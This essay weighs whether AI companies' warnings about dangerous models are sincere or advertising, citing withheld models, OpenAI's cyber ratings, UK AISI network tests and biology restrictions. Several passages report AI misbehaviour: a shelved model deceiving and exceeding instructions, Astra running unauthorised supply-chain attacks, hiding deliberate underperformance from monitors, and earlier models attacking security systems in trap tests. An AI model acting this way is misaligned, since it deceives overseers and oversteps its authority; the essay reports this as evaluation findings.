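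The calculation about investors and officials showed that one company can have both incentives, depending on how close a model is to a threshold. Evidence of a company's motive therefore can't establish which charge is correct.

### Costs chosen and costs imposed

Giving up money for safety is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, but it is weaker evidence when the company publicizes it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely advertising. If 60% of sincere companies and 40% of advertisers would announce a delay to a powerful model, the announcement raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 60%. If 30% of sincere companies but only 3% of advertisers would quietly cancel a model, an observer who found out about the cancellation should be about 91% sure that the company was sincere, though outsiders seldom find out what companies do quietly.

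| Case | Chosen or imposed | Cost | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 withheld (2019) | Chosen | Small, as OpenAI had no product on sale | Large |
| Claude Mythos Preview held back (April 2026) | Chosen | Sales to the general public | Large |
| Two Anthropic models withdrawn (June 2026) | Imposed | 19 days without them | Large |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed (August 2026) | Partly chosen | Delay and paused training | Large, and OpenAI sought it |
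| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (September 2026) | Chosen | A planned major release | Large, but only after a newspaper report |
| Biology features restricted | Chosen, under the companies' own policies | Some legitimate users | Small |

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-2, but outsiders could test Anthropic's reason. UK AISI had built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Anthropic got a great deal of attention from a model that most people couldn't buy, but the increase in ability was real.

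Two months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, described this as Washington "pulling the plug on Fable and Mythos". Because the government imposed the withdrawal, it is not evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. It supports a premise of the opposite charge, that a reputation for dangerous models can lose a company sales. The interruption also came at an especially bad time, since Anthropic had filed for its share offering only 11 days earlier. Someone who considers the warnings advertising might reply that the government's action was free confirmation of the models' power.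 The record share sale in November suggests that the episode did no lasting damage.

### OpenAI slows one Astra and shelves another

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI also gave the story to a news outlet before anyone else. Telling the public within a day is good disclosure, but offering a journalist an exclusive is also a standard way to get favourable attention.

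OpenAI had less choice about a wider slowdown later that month. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. TechSpot noted that, little more than a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with Senate action if they kept up their pace. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. Even if OpenAI had cared only about its reputation, it would have faced strong pressure to do something similar.

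Days before OpenAI announced the slowdown, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so if a public slowdown were reliably good advertising, Anthropic would have had the same reason as OpenAI to announce one.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after its first warning, but kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentioned the Critical rating in covering the launch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The rating probably helped to make OpenAI's boast about AGI believable. OpenAI also accepted a continuing cost that few readers would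 notice. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever outside users have it operate tools, "with significant compute cost".

OpenAI's treatment of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence of sincerity. The company had planned to release it in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. OpenAI confirmed this only afterwards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

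OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion that month, so it had an unusually strong reason to release an impressive model. It apparently didn't plan to advertise the cancellation, and deception makes a product less attractive to businesses that give it access to their files. For that reason, though, the decision may have been ordinary quality control, since a customer whose agent lied or took unauthorised actions might cancel a contract or sue. OpenAI also lost little by cancelling, because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release during a difficult funding round, but not that it would do so for a danger that customers never notice.

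### Restrictions on biology

Restrictions on biology come closer to testing whether warnings of danger serve as advertising, since most customers would never notice if a model helped someone plan an attack. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind-6 to trusted users, so both companies turn away people who would pay.

Some of the people blocked by safety filters have legitimate reasons to ask. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, in a report summarised by OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, said that the information used to create a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". A filter that blocks attackers will therefore sometimes block vaccine researchers. When those researchers complain, the company loses goodwill with customers it wants and gets little good publicity in return. Such complaints are better evidence that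 the company is giving something up for safety than its own statement that it takes safety seriously.

Restrictions on access are poor evidence of how large the danger is, because a company that had exaggerated the risk would refuse the same researchers as one that had measured it correctly. Restrictions can also pay for themselves, since they reduce the risk of a disaster that would ruin the company, and vetted customers may pay more for special access.

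### An outside test of the cybersecurity rating

OpenAI's policy rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its rating of GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the benchmark with 20 newer flaws. While working on those, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws.

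Three months later, UK AISI checked the claim on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

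| Model | OpenAI's rating | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

UK AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. The model that OpenAI had rated High failed every time, so the difference in rating matched a large difference in ability. The testers had underestimated the models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

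The test has limits. UK AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test on one network is also better evidence for the part of the definition about attacking a hardened target than for the part about finding flaws in many real systems.

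In another outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on actual software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. One could therefore argue that OpenAI applied the Critical label slightly early, but not that it invented the danger.

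OpenAI's reassuring claims about the same model are harder to confirm. On 1 September it called Astra "our most aligned model to date". Some of its tests contained traps meant to draw a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of those tests and Astra in none. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on.

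Both results may be right, since Astra could have improved in the situations OpenAI tested and got worse in those UK AISI tested. UK AISI also published after the launch, and nothing indicates that OpenAI had seen the finding when it made its claim. OpenAI had disclosed other bad news, including that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when testers pushed it to do so. Still, OpenAI's claim that Astra was powerful has held up better than its claim that Astra was well behaved. A seller would gain most if its product sounded both powerful and safe, so critics should examine reassuring statements at least as closely as frightening ones.

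### Why biology has no equivalent test

The cybersecurity test was both safe and convincing because the model carried out a real attack on a simulated network. The result was also clear, since the model either gained control of the network or didn't. UK AISI could repeat the attack cheaply. At the median cost per run, all 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would total about $2,000.

Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology, because confirming that a model can help create a dangerous new pathogen would mean creating one. Uplift trials use harmless stand-ins, and people can dispute how closely these resemble the real task. The trials also need people to do the laboratory work. Active Site's trial took up to about 24,000 hours of its participants' time, and its results were consistent with both no benefit and a substantial one. The companies had newer models by the time Active Site published the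 results.

Biological dangers are also harder to disclose than software flaws. When Astra finds an unknown flaw in a program, OpenAI can report it to the program's maintainers, who can confirm that it exists and repair it. An expert who confirmed that a model's idea for a biological weapon would work could not report it to anyone able to fix the problem quickly, and publishing the evidence would spread the idea.

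A mistaken biology rating can therefore survive much longer than a mistaken one in cybersecurity. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" warning about Astra received strong outside support in less than four months. Anthropic used similar words about biology when it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, and no trial had settled the matter by December 2026. The success of the cybersecurity rating is some reason to trust OpenAI's judgement in general, but a company that wanted to exaggerate or conceal a danger would choose a subject where outsiders couldn't easily catch it.

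### Telling sincerity from salesmanship

OpenAI's cybersecurity warning was largely accurate, and it also made the company's new product sound extraordinary. The engineers who found the danger may have been alarmed while the people planning the launch were pleased, and an executive could easily have felt both.

Such warnings arouse suspicion partly because companies see their models first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that laboratories work with new models weeks before their release and have early data on future ones months in advance. People who know only the released models will therefore find even an honest warning exaggerated, and they can't tell it from a dishonest one until they get access to the newer model.

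Even before then, some evidence could distinguish between the motives, and internal messages would be the most direct. If safety staff proposed a rating before anyone discussed the launch, and managers didn't change it, publicity probably didn't determine the rating. A message asking for a more alarming rating because investors would like it would show that publicity did.

Corrections would also be informative, because a company that cares about accuracy should sometimes announce that a model is less dangerous than it had feared, even though this makes the model sound weaker. OpenAI came close when it released GPT-2 in full. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove its new safeguards from Claude Opus 4 if it found they weren't needed. If years of biological testing lead only to higher risk ratings, either the models keep becoming more dangerous or the companies have no interest in finding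 out that they were wrong. Outside testers would need to re-examine the older models to determine which is true.
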